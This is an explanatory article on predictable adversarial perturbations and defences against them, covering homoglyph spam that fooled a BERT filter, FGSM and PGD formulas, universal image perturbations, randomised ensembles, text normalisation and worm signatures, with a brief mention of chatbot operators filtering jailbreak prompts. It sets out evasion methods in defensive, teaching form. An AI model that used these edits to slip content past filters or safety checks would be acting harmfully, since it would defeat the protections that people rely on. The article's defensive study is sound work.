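# Predictable adversarial perturbations and defences against known attacks

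## What makes an adversarial perturbation predictable?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that is meant to make a machine-learning model err without changing the correct answer. Researchers have built perturbations for photographs, speech recordings, program code and text messages. An attacker can save effort by reusing one, such as by adding the same noise to every picture or using the same spelling trick in every message. A defender who learns the pattern can look for it, reverse it, or train the model on examples that contain it. How well these defences work depends on how well the defender can predict the next attack from the last few.

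A spam filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input (here the text of a message) a label from a fixed list (here "spam" or "legitimate"). Suppose it correctly labels a message about a cash prize as spam. The sender then replaces each Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, a swap that security researchers call homoglyph substitution. The recipient still reads "cash", but the two letters have different numbers in Unicode, the standard that computers use to encode text. The filter therefore receives a string that probably never occurred in its training data, and it may change the label to "legitimate".

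Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, measured how much replacing letters with look-alikes weakens spam filters. The Android messaging app Mezo caught 89.6% of their spam messages before the substitution and 41.2% afterwards. BERT, a language model they had trained as a spam filter, fell from 99.0% to 41.3%. To check that the trick works outside the laboratory, they sent ten messages with each kind of alteration from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone, over ordinary SMS and its successor RCS. The look-alike letters arrived intact, but a related trick that uses a hidden control character to reverse the order of the text did not survive transmission.

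A perturbation is a change to an existing input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the broader term "adversarial example" for any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including one made from scratch.

### The edit as a formula

The usual notation is x′ = x + δ, where x is the original input, δ is the perturbation and x′ is the result. For a picture, x is a long list of pixel values and δ is the list of amounts the attacker adds to them. A size limit ε (epsilon) keeps the picture recognisable. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Letters can't be added together like pixel values, so the limit takes other forms for text. In their tests of visible misspellings, Salman and colleagues allowed one changed character per keyword and left web links and phone numbers alone,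 since a scam with a broken link is of little use to its sender.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute δ from its loss, written L(θ, x, y). The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output for input x is from the correct label y, given the model's internal parameters θ. Training adjusts θ to make the loss smaller. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts x to make the loss larger. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether a slight increase in its value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

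x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

FGSM is a one-step attack because it computes the gradient once. It keeps only the gradient's sign for each pixel and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Small shifts to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, then moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the total by ε · m · n. The images of handwritten digits in their experiments have 784 pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With ε = 0.25, the combined shift equals that of changing 196 pixels of average weight from black to white. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small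 shifts to add up in the same way.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a defence:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, and α is the step size, usually smaller than ε. Π is projection, which resets any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. The attacker starts from a random point within the limit, recomputes the gradient after each step, and can repeat the procedure from another starting point. PGD is therefore an iterative attack, and iterative attacks can succeed more often than FGSM. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that FGSM produced errors on 63% to 69% of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection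 of labelled photographs. An iterative attack that pushed each picture towards the label the model rated least likely succeeded on more than 99%.

### Four degrees of predictability

A defender can predict the parts of an attack that stay the same from one input to the next. For example, a defender who has collected ten attacked inputs can use what the attacks have in common to predict some of what the eleventh will contain.

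A perturbation is easiest to predict when the attacker makes the same edit every time. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single faint noise pattern can change a network's label for most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of pictures one at a time. Wherever the current pattern fails to change the label, it makes the smallest addition that does, then trims the pattern back to the size limit. The attacker can then add the finished pattern to any new picture without further computation. Other examples are a fixed string that a spammer pastes into every message and the road-sign stickers in *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), which sit in the same place on every sign.

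Ten samples are more than enough to identify a fixed string or a visible sticker, since the defender only has to look for what they share. A faint noise pattern is harder to recover. If the defender has the original of even one attacked picture, subtracting it gives the pattern, except at pixels that were already fully black or white. Without an original, averaging ten attacked photographs leaves traces of scenery that can hide the noise. The attacker can also choose from many such patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues generated five for the same network and compared them using a similarity score that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. No pair scored above 0.1, so a defender who has found one pattern knows little about the one that might replace it.

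Homoglyph substitution applies the same rule, replacing characters with lookalikes, to different text. Ten spam messages may have no words in common, yet each contains Cyrillic letters inside otherwise Latin words. A defender who notices this can anticipate many substitutions that are not in the sample, because lists of lookalikes already exist. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of hidden-character tricks in program code, notes that the Unicode Consortium publishes lists of characters that look identical or that people easily confuse. The defender cannot tell from the sample whether the spammer will switch to another edit family next month, such as inserting invisible characters.

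A one-step attack on a known model, such as FGSM, applies the same algorithm to every picture but produces a different δ each time. A defender who had the original pictures would notice that almost every pixel has moved up or down by exactly the same amount, which would reveal both the method and ε. If the defender also has the model the attacker used, they can then run the formula on other pictures to produce as many further samples as they need. Kurakin and colleagues describe one-step attacks that use the true label as "a very simple and predictable transformation", and they presume that the output of iterative attacks is more varied.

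If the model is simple enough, the one-step attack makes the same edit to every image, apart from its sign. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The gradient has the same signs as the model's weights, reversed for one of the two digits, so the attack adds one pattern to every image of one digit and subtracts it from every image of the other.

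An attack is least predictable when the attacker recomputes it against the current defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, for example, retrained a network called VGG-F on pictures carrying ten known universal patterns, then ran their algorithm again on the retrained network. The new pattern changed the labels of 76.2% of pictures, compared with 93.7% before the retraining. A defender can still learn something about the attacker's method and size limit from ten samples of such an attack, but the patterns themselves go out of date as soon as the defence changes and the attacker runs the search again.

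How predictable a perturbation is depends as much on the attacker's behaviour as on the attack algorithm. If an attacker runs PGD on last year's copy of a model, the defender knows both the algorithm and the model, and has time to reproduce the attack. The perturbation is less predictable if the attacker runs PGD on the current model with its defences switched on, because it is then computed against those defences.

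### Weak, visible and transferable are different properties

A predictable attack can still be strong. The VGG-F pattern never changed, so anyone with a copy could have said in advance what it would do to each pixel. It still altered the label of 93.7% of pictures that the algorithm had not used to compute it. The two patterns for 3s and 7s raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

A perturbation's predictability is also separate from its visibility. The VGG-F pattern shifted no pixel by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, and people could hardly see it. The printed sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) is equally fixed but plainly visible. When it was placed on a table, an image classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. Visible edits can also be hard to predict. Gilmer and colleagues mention people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and crop the picture,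 or film a television screen, to get past automatic copyright checks. Viewers willingly accept the degraded picture, so the next streamer can always degrade it in a different way.

An edit is transferable if it causes errors in models other than the one used to compute it. The VGG-F pattern changed 93.7% of labels on VGG-F but only 42.1% on a related network, VGG-16, although a defender who has seen the pattern knows it equally well in both cases. Transferability and predictability are still linked in practice. Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step attacks transfer somewhat better than iterative ones, so an attacker who lacks access to the target model and has to work on a substitute has some reason to choose a one-step attack, which is more predictable.

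### Attackers and error rates

A static attacker does not change the attack after the defence is deployed, while an adaptive attacker designs or adjusts it against the defence in place. In Gilmer and colleagues' statistical account, an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model always draws its inputs from the same distribution. The defender then has the advantage of moving second, and can collect samples and train on them. If the procedure depends on the defender's model, the distribution changes whenever the model changes.

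The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Studies count it differently, which can mislead readers. Mezo missed 58.8% of spam after the letter swap, but it had missed 10.4% of the same spam without the swap, so the swap did not cause all of those misses. Research on universal perturbations usually reports a "fooling ratio" instead, which is the share of pictures whose label changes, whether or not the original label was right. All the VGG-F percentages above are fooling ratios.

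The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a defence wrongly flags or blocks. A detection rate means little without it. Plino, a text-filtering service that Salman and colleagues tested, caught 83.4% of spam but also flagged 65.0% of legitimate messages. When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make false alarms a sizeable share of flagged inputs. If 500 of 10,000 messages are spam, a filter that catches 98.66% of spam with a false-positive rate of 0.82% will catch 493 spam messages and block 78 legitimate ones, so about one in seven flagged messages is a false alarm.

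### Three ways to neutralise an attack

Claims that a defence "neutralises" a known attack can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The defence may flag the input. A filter could reject any message that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters within a word, without working out what the message said. That may be enough for spam, but a car's camera system that flags a road sign as tampered with still has to find out what the sign requires. *Occluded Oculus* (2026), a paper on disguising an author's writing style, notes that many languages already use more than one script, and a crude mixed-script rule would also flag some ordinary messages in those languages.

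The defender can also undo the edit. The filter replaces each Cyrillic look-alike with the Latin letter it resembles, a step called normalisation, and then classifies the restored text. *Occluded Oculus* acknowledges that such specialised preprocessing could "trivially" disable its own character substitutions. Images need more processing because the defender has to estimate the noise before removing it. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that pairs a network that removes universal patterns from images with a separate detector that flags them.

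A model may also classify the edited input correctly without flagging or restoring it. This usually takes adversarial training, in which developers train the model on perturbed inputs with their correct labels. After Salman and colleagues retrained BERT on examples of all the edits in their study, it caught 99.5% of the homoglyph spam, up from 41.3%, but its false-positive rate on ordinary messages rose from 0.30% to 0.82%.

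## Why does a fixed edit lose its effect once it is known?

Suppose a spammer puts the same Cyrillic look-alikes into every message. The argument that this trick will stop working has five premises:

1. The attacker makes the same edit, or follows the same editing rule, every time.
2. The defender can work out what the edit is.
3. Harmless inputs rarely contain it.
4. The defender can change the system that the attacker is trying to fool.
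5. The attacker keeps using the edit after the change.

Any of the five can be false, but if all are true, the defender can add a rule that flags or reverses the edit, ordinary users will hardly notice the rule, and the spammer's next message will fail.

### Where each premise can fail

Repetition fails when the attacker computes a new perturbation for every input, as PGD does.

A defender can fail to identify an edit even when the edited text is fully visible. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) simulated a spammer who replaces up to 20 words per message with synonyms. The result is ordinary English, and the word "inexpensive" doesn't show that the sender first wrote "cheap". Their filter used naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail and adds up the scores. It missed 94 of 481 spam messages before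 the substitutions and 408 afterwards. A second version that accounted for the spammer's strategy still missed 164.

The premise about harmless inputs still holds when the spammer adds innocent words instead, because only the edited message as a whole has to be rare in harmless mail. The added words are each common in legitimate mail, so a rule against them would block a great deal of it. With up to 20 additions per message, all 481 spam messages got past the ordinary filter. The strategy-aware version missed only 93 and blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate messages.

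A defender may also understand an attack but lack the means to stop it. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) report in *Universal Adversarial Training* that universal patterns for ImageNet typically shift pixels by up to 10 levels out of 255, while a pattern computed for one picture often needs only 2. They also report that nobody could yet train an ImageNet network to withstand per-picture perturbations of up to 10 levels. In other cases the obstacle is simpler, such as a camera that never receives software updates.

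The last premise, that the attacker carries on as before, has often been false for spam. Dalvi and colleagues recount that spammers beat the early naive Bayes filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. When filters began to detect these tricks, the spammers moved on to new ones.

An attacker can also reuse an old edit. When Dalvi and colleagues let their simulated spammer and filter take turns, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer would add words that the current filter treated as innocent. After retraining, the filter treated those words as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then learned that they were innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. A defender can avoid this cycle by training against all the earlier edits, not only the latest. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial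 Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in its fictitious play method.

### The contest as a game

How much an attacker gains by switching depends on who has to commit first, and game theory offers a way to measure that gain. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) describes attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The defender chooses a classifier, the attacker chooses how to perturb the inputs, and the score is the resulting error rate.

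Take an invented game with two edits, A and B, and two defences. Each defence works against one edit, holding its success rate to 5%, while the other edit succeeds 90% of the time:

| | Defence against A | Defence against B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 5% | 90% |
| Edit B | 90% | 5% |

An attacker who always uses edit A ends up succeeding 5% of the time, because the defender notices and installs the defence against A. If the defender has to choose first and the attacker can see the choice, the attacker uses the other edit and succeeds 90% of the time.

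The attacker can also toss a fair coin before each message to choose the edit. The success rate is then (5 + 90)/2 = 47.5%, whichever defence is in place. Knowing about the coin doesn't help the defender unless they can see how it landed before choosing a defence. A biased coin is worse for the attacker. If A comes up with probability p, the defence against A holds the success rate to 5p + 90(1 − p) per cent. When p is 0.8, the attacker is still only partly predictable, but the success rate falls to 22%, less than half the rate with a fair coin.

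The general rule is the minimax inequality. Write V(a, d) for the success rate of edit a against defence d. Then

max over a of [ min over d of V(a, d) ] ≤ min over d of [ max over a of V(a, d) ]

On the left, the attacker commits to an edit and the defender picks the best reply. On the right, the defender commits and the attacker replies. In the example, the left side is 5% and the right side is 90%. The left side can never be larger. For any edit a₀ and defence d₀, the defender's best reply to a₀ leaves the attacker with at most V(a₀, d₀), and the attacker's best reply to d₀ yields at least V(a₀, d₀). The attacker therefore never gets more by going first than by going second, and the defender never does worse by going second.

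If both players may randomise and each has a finite number of options, the two sides of the inequality become equal. In the example both sides equal 47.5%, because a defender who chooses between the two defences by tossing a fair coin limits either edit to that figure. Real attackers and defenders have infinitely many options, and Pinot and colleagues point out that the standard theorems then no longer apply. They prove that without randomisation the two sides are never equal, provided that the attacker is penalised at least slightly for needless edits. An attack meant to work on every classifier is therefore always weaker than one tailored to the classifier in use, and a defender who retrains against the best current attack will then face a different best attack.

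This assumes that the defender can install only one defence at a time. With text, the defender can often combine defences, because a filter can replace look-alike letters and strip invisible characters in the same pass. If a combined defence limits each edit to a 5% success rate, the attacker gets 5% regardless of who moves first, and choosing at random doesn't help. Even a combined defence that limits each edit only to 20% is far better than alternating between two specialised ones. The attacker then has to find an edit C that the defence does not cover.

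Sometimes a defender can cover a whole class of edits without listing them. Shafahi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, while continually updating a universal pattern against it. They then computed a new universal pattern against the finished network. With this pattern applied, the network still classified 91.8% of pictures correctly, compared with 9.2% for a network trained in the ordinary way.

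Covering more attacks can cause more false alarms. If two filters each block 0.5% of legitimate messages, running both could block up to 1%. A zero-sum game scored on attack success doesn't count false alarms, so Dalvi and colleagues score each side separately. Their filter loses 1 point for missing a spam message and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate one (the results above use the 10-point penalty). The spammer earns 20 points for each message that gets through and loses 1 for each word changed, which sets the 20-word limit.

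### Choosing the defence at random

The coin toss suggests a practical defence, which is to keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each input. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when this helps with two classifiers. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each classifier err. Let q be the share of inputs for which the attacker can fool either classifier, but has no single perturbation that fools both. Random choice beats the better classifier if, and only if,

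q > |η₁ − η₂|

In that case an even mix is best, and its error rate is (η₁ + η₂ − q)/2. Otherwise the defender should always use the better classifier.

The game with edits A and B fits this formula. An attacker who sees the defence succeeds 90% of the time, so η₁ and η₂ are both 90%. Suppose each edit succeeds against the defence built for it on the same 5% of inputs, and that these inputs are among the 90%. Then q is 85%, and the formula gives (90 + 90 − 85)/2 = 47.5%. When mixing helps, it can at most halve the weaker classifier's error rate. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that q is hard to make large in practice, because a perturbation that fools one network often fools another.

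Pinot and colleagues were more optimistic, proving that for any single classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower worst-case error. In their illustration, points lie on either side of a classifier's boundary, and an attacker can push eight of them across it. Moving the boundary by adversarial training prevents five of these attacks but allows four new ones, so seven succeed. If the defender instead switches at random between the original classifier and one that counters the attack on it, two attacks always succeed and nine succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

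They then built such a mixture for CIFAR-10. They trained one network adversarially and a second on images perturbed to fool the first, and used the second for 20% of inputs. Under a PGD attack on the mixture, accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

The advantage came from a weak test. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, point out that this version of PGD follows the gradient of the average loss. If one direction fools the first network and another fools the second, the average direction may fool neither. Their attack works on the networks one at a time and keeps each change that does not raise the average accuracy. When they rebuilt the mixture with a small network, it scored 61.1% under the old test and 40.7% under theirs. The adversarially trained network alone scored 45.7%, so choosing between networks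 at random had made the defence worse. Their later theorem helps explain why, because an attacker could fool the second network on every input, which made the gap between η₁ and η₂ too large for mixing to help.

The two-by-two game can mislead when the attacker has an edit C that works against all the defences, as a further experiment in the 2022 paper shows. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three networks from an earlier project. Each classified about 87% of pictures correctly when the perturbation was aimed at one of the other two, and failed completely when it was aimed at itself. If every perturbation could fool only its own target, a random choice among the three would have kept about 58% accuracy. Their attack reduced it to 14.9%, so it must have found many perturbations that fooled several networks at once.

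Randomising the input runs into the same difficulty. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position on a blank background before classifying it. An adversarially trained network with this defence came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defence contest, while the same kind of network without it ranked 56th. Pictures 299 pixels wide on a 331-pixel background have 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that got past the defence without guessing the combination, by optimising the perturbation across the random choices so that it worked for most of them. Keeping the draw secret protects the defender only if no single perturbation succeeds against most draws.

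### When can the defender undo an edit?

A defender who knows the edit may be able to reverse it and recover the original. Exact reversal is possible if the edit never turns two different originals that the system might receive into the same input.

A defender who knows the noise pattern added to an input can subtract it to recover the original: x = x′ − δ. People who try to remove digital watermarks use the same fact. A watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher adds to a picture or recording to trace copies. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) compare attacks on watermarks with attacks on machine learning, and note that anyone who has estimated the pattern can remove it perfectly.

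Normalising look-alike letters is nearly as easy, and it restores the text exactly if the original was entirely in Latin script. If the sender quoted a Russian word, normalisation would corrupt it by replacing only some of its letters. A filter can avoid most of this damage by normalising only the words that mix the two scripts.

Other edits destroy information. Deleting the "r" from "free" gives "fee", which also appears in honest messages about fees. Any rule that restores the "r" will also damage those honest messages. Noise patterns can lose information in a similar way at the ends of the brightness scale. If the pattern adds 10 to a pixel, every original value from 245 to 255 becomes 255, because the scale goes no higher. Subtracting 10 then gives 245 for all eleven values, an error of up to 10 levels.

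The defender doesn't always need the original, however, because a filter only has to get the label right. Dalvi and colleagues' strategy-aware filter never tries to work out which message the spammer started from. It adds up all the possibilities:

P(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every message x that the spammer would turn into x′

x′ is the message that arrives. To find the terms in the sum, the filter identifies the spam messages that the spammer could disguise as x′ with the least effort. A message that looks barely innocent enough to pass gets a higher spam score, because the easiest disguise for many spam messages would produce that message. Legitimate senders don't disguise anything, so the probability for legitimate mail stays the same. The filter could therefore catch spam padded with innocent words without blocking legitimate messages that contain those words.

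The calculation depends on strong assumptions. The filter must have the spammer's costs and strategy, and the spammer must know exactly how the old filter works and prepare each message against it. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly.

### Detecting a known noise pattern

A defender has to detect a faint noise pattern before subtracting it. Watermark detectors solve the same problem, except that the defender, not the attacker, adds the watermark. The simplest detector that Quiring and colleagues describe, which engineers call a matched filter, multiplies each pixel by the corresponding entry of the pattern, adds up the products and reports a watermark if the total exceeds a threshold.

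Its accuracy is easy to work out in an idealised case. Suppose the pattern w has n entries, each either +ε or −ε. A colour picture has three values per pixel, so n is three times the number of pixels. Suppose also that the defender has subtracted the average brightness, and that the remaining values zᵢ are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The score is

S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

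Without the pattern, S has mean 0. Each term has variance ε²σ², so the total has variance nε²σ² and standard deviation εσ√n. If the attacker has added the pattern, each term also gains wᵢ² = ε², which raises the mean to nε² and leaves the spread unchanged. The separation between the two cases, counted in standard deviations, is

nε² / (εσ√n) = ε√n / σ

A defender who knows the pattern can test for it by multiplying each of a picture's n pixel values by the matching value in the pattern and adding the products. The pattern's contribution to this sum grows in proportion to n, while chance agreement between the picture and the pattern grows only with √n, so the pattern is easier to detect when n is large. Many small shifts can add up in the same way to a large change in a classifier's output.

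With ε = 2 and σ = 40, a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture has n = 150,528 and a separation of about 19 standard deviations. A threshold of 3.1 would wrongly flag one clean picture in a thousand and miss almost no attacked ones. A 32 by 32 picture has n = 3,072 and a separation of about 2.8, so the same threshold would catch roughly 37% of attacked pictures. Universal patterns are usually stronger than ε = 2. At ε = 10 levels, which Shafahi and colleagues give as typical for ImageNet, the separation for the larger picture would be about 97.

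Raw photographs violate the assumption of independent noise, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. A pattern that brightens the top of the picture and darkens the bottom will match many unedited photographs of the sky. Suppose both the scene and the pattern are constant within every block of 8 by 8 pixels. The 64 pixels in a block then provide no more evidence than one, and the separation falls by a factor of √64 = 8, from about 19 to 2.4. A pattern that alternates between plus and minus within each block would be easier to find than the formula predicts, because the scene would cancel out. Defenders can reduce the problem by first subtracting from each pixel a prediction based on its neighbours. This removes much of the scene, but also the smooth parts of the pattern.

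A defender can search for many known patterns at once. Storing them is easy because, as Pérolat and colleagues observe, a universal perturbation takes up only as much memory as a single image. But trying more patterns makes it more likely that one will match a clean image by chance. With K patterns, the probability of at least one false match is at most K times the probability for a single pattern. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, the threshold must be about 1.6 standard deviations for one pattern and about 5.3 for a million.

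The threshold rises so slowly because the chance of a Gaussian variable exceeding t standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). The threshold therefore grows only like √(2 ln K). For the 224 by 224 picture, 5.3 is still far below 19, and the main drawback of the larger library is computing time, about 150 billion multiplications per picture. For the 32 by 32 picture, the higher threshold would let through more than 99% of attacked images.

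A library is useful only if the attacker reuses a pattern in it. If the attacker computes a new pattern whose signs are unrelated to those of an old one, the old template's score typically shifts by only ε/σ, or 0.05 standard deviations, far too little to notice. An attacker who does this for every picture leaves the defender with no useful template to store, even if the defender has the original of every picture attacked so far and can recover each past pattern exactly.

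## How can a defender recognise a known edit and remove it?

The simplest way to recognise a known attack is to record it and look for exact copies. Defenders usually store a hash, a short code computed from a file. Two different files almost never have the same hash, so a mail server can check each new message against millions of known scams and hardly ever block a legitimate one. However, changing a single character of a message changes its hash completely. Hashes also work poorly against perturbations, because an attacker adds the same edit to many different inputs. Two different photographs with the same noise pattern have unrelated hashes, so the defender would only catch an attacker who sent the same edited photograph twice.

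If a spammer pastes the same string into every message, the filter can search for that string. One extra character in the middle of the string defeats the search. The filter will also flag harmless messages that quote the string, such as one from a customer asking their bank whether a forwarded scam is real.

A regular expression describes a group of strings in one line. For example, `f\W*r\W*e\W*e` matches the letters of "free" with any number of spaces or punctuation marks between them, so it catches "f-r-e-e" and "f.r.e.e" as well as the normal spelling. It also matches "freedom" and part of "if reeds grow", where the "f" of "if" comes just before "ree". The defender can remove both false alarms by requiring the match to start and end at a word boundary, but the spammer can still evade the expression by writing "fr33". Operators of AI chatbots use similar expressions against known jailbreaks,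 prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

### Restoring text to a standard form

With normalisation, the defender doesn't have to list every variant of a word. Suppose a spammer disguises "Get free cash now" in three ways. They put a zero-width space, which is invisible, into "free", replace the "a" in "cash" with its Cyrillic look-alike, and write "now" in the full-width letters that Unicode provides for use alongside Chinese and Japanese characters. In the table, ▯ marks the zero-width space and square brackets mark the Cyrillic letter.

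| Step | Message after the step |
|---|---|
| Message arrives | Get fr▯ee c[а]sh ｎｏｗ |
| Apply Unicode's compatibility conversion | Get fr▯ee c[а]sh now |
| Delete invisible characters | Get free c[а]sh now |
| Replace look-alikes in words that mix scripts | Get free cash now |

Unicode's compatibility conversion, NFKC, replaces full-width letters with ordinary ones. It does not change the Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin "a". A filter that applies only NFKC will therefore miss homoglyph substitutions. Reversing them requires a separate list of look-alike characters.

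The filter should also delete invisible characters before it checks for mixed scripts. Otherwise, the spammer could put a zero-width space on each side of the Cyrillic letter. If the filter treated these spaces as gaps between words, it would find "c", "а" and "sh", each in a single script, and change nothing.

The spammer can still get past the last step by writing a whole word in look-alikes. The Cyrillic letters "рау" look like "pay" but don't mix scripts, so the filter leaves them alone. If the defender converts every Cyrillic look-alike to a Latin letter, the filter will misread real Russian words such as "сор" (litter), which becomes "cop". One compromise is to classify the message with and without the conversion and flag it if either version looks like spam, but this causes more false alarms.

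Normalisation can damage harmless text in other ways. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate parts of a word, and many emoji, such as some families, are several emoji joined by a different invisible character. Deleting these characters changes the spelling or splits the family into separate people. The filter can check a normalised copy and deliver the original, so that the reader gets undamaged text. That doesn't help if the filter blocks messages merely for containing unusual characters. For example, a rule against mixing scripts within a word would flag "μm", the symbol for micrometre, which joins a Greek letter to a Latin one.

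### Learning a signature from samples

Writing rules by hand is too slow against a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine by exploiting a software flaw. Security researchers have therefore built systems that derive a rule from captured samples. Polymorphic worms make this harder by encrypting most of their code differently in every copy, so two copies may have no long string in common. Newsome, Karp and Song (2005), in *Polygraph*, observed that some bytes must stay the same for the attack to work, including keywords in the network request and part of the memory address that the worm uses to take control of the program.

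One worm-detection system compares a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of ordinary traffic and extracts short strings, called tokens, that recur in the suspicious pool. A single token is rarely enough to identify a worm, since "HTTP/1.1" may appear in every copy of the worm but also in ordinary web requests. The system can therefore require several tokens, require them in a particular order, or give each token a score and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

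An attacker can mislead a system like this by planting decoys. For example, a spammer might end every message in one campaign with the same footer, then drop it in the next. A filter that has learned to require the footer will miss the new messages. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved that decoys can force any program that learns signatures by extracting patterns to make mistakes.

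The proof works like a guessing game. Suppose the worm needs n tokens, and the attacker can hide each one among decoys, leaving the learning program with r equally plausible candidates for it. The attacker sends a message that contains every candidate for all but one of the tokens, and half of the candidates for the remaining one. The message is an attack if that half includes the token the worm needs, and harmless otherwise. An attacker who can run the learning program in advance knows how it will classify the message, and can design the worm so that this classification is wrong. Each mistake rules out half of the remaining candidates for that token, so the attacker can force log₂ r mistakes per token, or n log₂ r in total.

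With four tokens and 16 candidates for each, that comes to 16 mistakes. The total is higher if the defender insists on never blocking harmless traffic, because the signature must then include every candidate that the program has not yet ruled out. The attacker can leave out one decoy at a time and force 4 × 15 = 60 misses. Each miss may allow many infections, since the worm keeps spreading until the defender discovers the mistake and issues a new signature. If the attacker can't make convincing decoys, each token has only one candidate (r = 1) and both totals are zero.

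### Repairing a picture before classifying it

A matched filter can find only the noise patterns that the defender already has. In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) trained a network to remove patterns that were not in its training data.

They first made patterns to train on. For each of three image classifiers, they used Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm to compute 25 universal patterns that changed no pixel by more than 10 levels out of 255, and set 5 aside for testing. Because the algorithm is slow, they randomly combined the other 20 to make more, bringing the training set to 250. They made a second set in the same way, but limited the total size of the pattern instead of the change to each pixel.

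Next, they placed a new network, the Perturbation Rectifying Network, in front of the classifier. It alters each picture without changing its size and passes the result to the classifier. They trained it on 200,000 cropped pictures, about half of them carrying a pattern, so that the classifier would give each altered picture the same label as the clean version. The rectifying network therefore didn't have to restore every pixel, as long as it removed whatever changed the label. The classifier stayed the same, so a defender can add the rectifying network to a system already in use.

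The detector subtracts the repaired picture from the incoming one, converts the difference to greyscale and measures its strength at each spatial frequency, from broad patches to fine grain. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, uses these measurements to classify the incoming picture as perturbed or clean. The classifier receives the repaired picture if a perturbation is detected and the incoming picture otherwise, because Akhtar and colleagues found that unnecessary repairs sometimes reduced accuracy on clean pictures by 1–2%.

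With the GoogLeNet classifier, the detector was right about 98.5% of test pictures, roughly half of which carried one of the five reserved patterns. The whole system's accuracy was 96.4% of what the classifier achieved on clean pictures, even though each pattern alone could change at least 80% of labels. The test patterns shared little with the training patterns pixel by pixel, as no two had a similarity score above 0.15. This means the rectifying network had learned more than the specific patterns it was trained on.

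The GoogLeNet detector had also learned something specific to how Akhtar and colleagues made the patterns. When they trained it on patterns with a limit on total size and tested it on patterns with a limit per pixel, its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 81.3%. Changing the attacker's network had a larger effect on the repairs. Against patterns computed for another classifier, CaffeNet, a system trained on GoogLeNet's patterns achieved 73.8% of clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for a system trained on CaffeNet's own patterns.

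All of these tests used a static attacker. Akhtar and colleagues recommend keeping the rectifying network secret, since an attacker with a copy could compute perturbations against both networks together. They argue that stronger perturbations would be easier to detect.

### Detectors for many kinds of attack

Many detectors catch one kind of attack and miss another. Feature squeezing, for example, smooths a picture and flags it if the classifier's output changes substantially. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) tested it on CIFAR-10 and found that, at a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 100% of pictures perturbed with the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that searches for the smallest effective change, but only 33% of those perturbed with FGSM.

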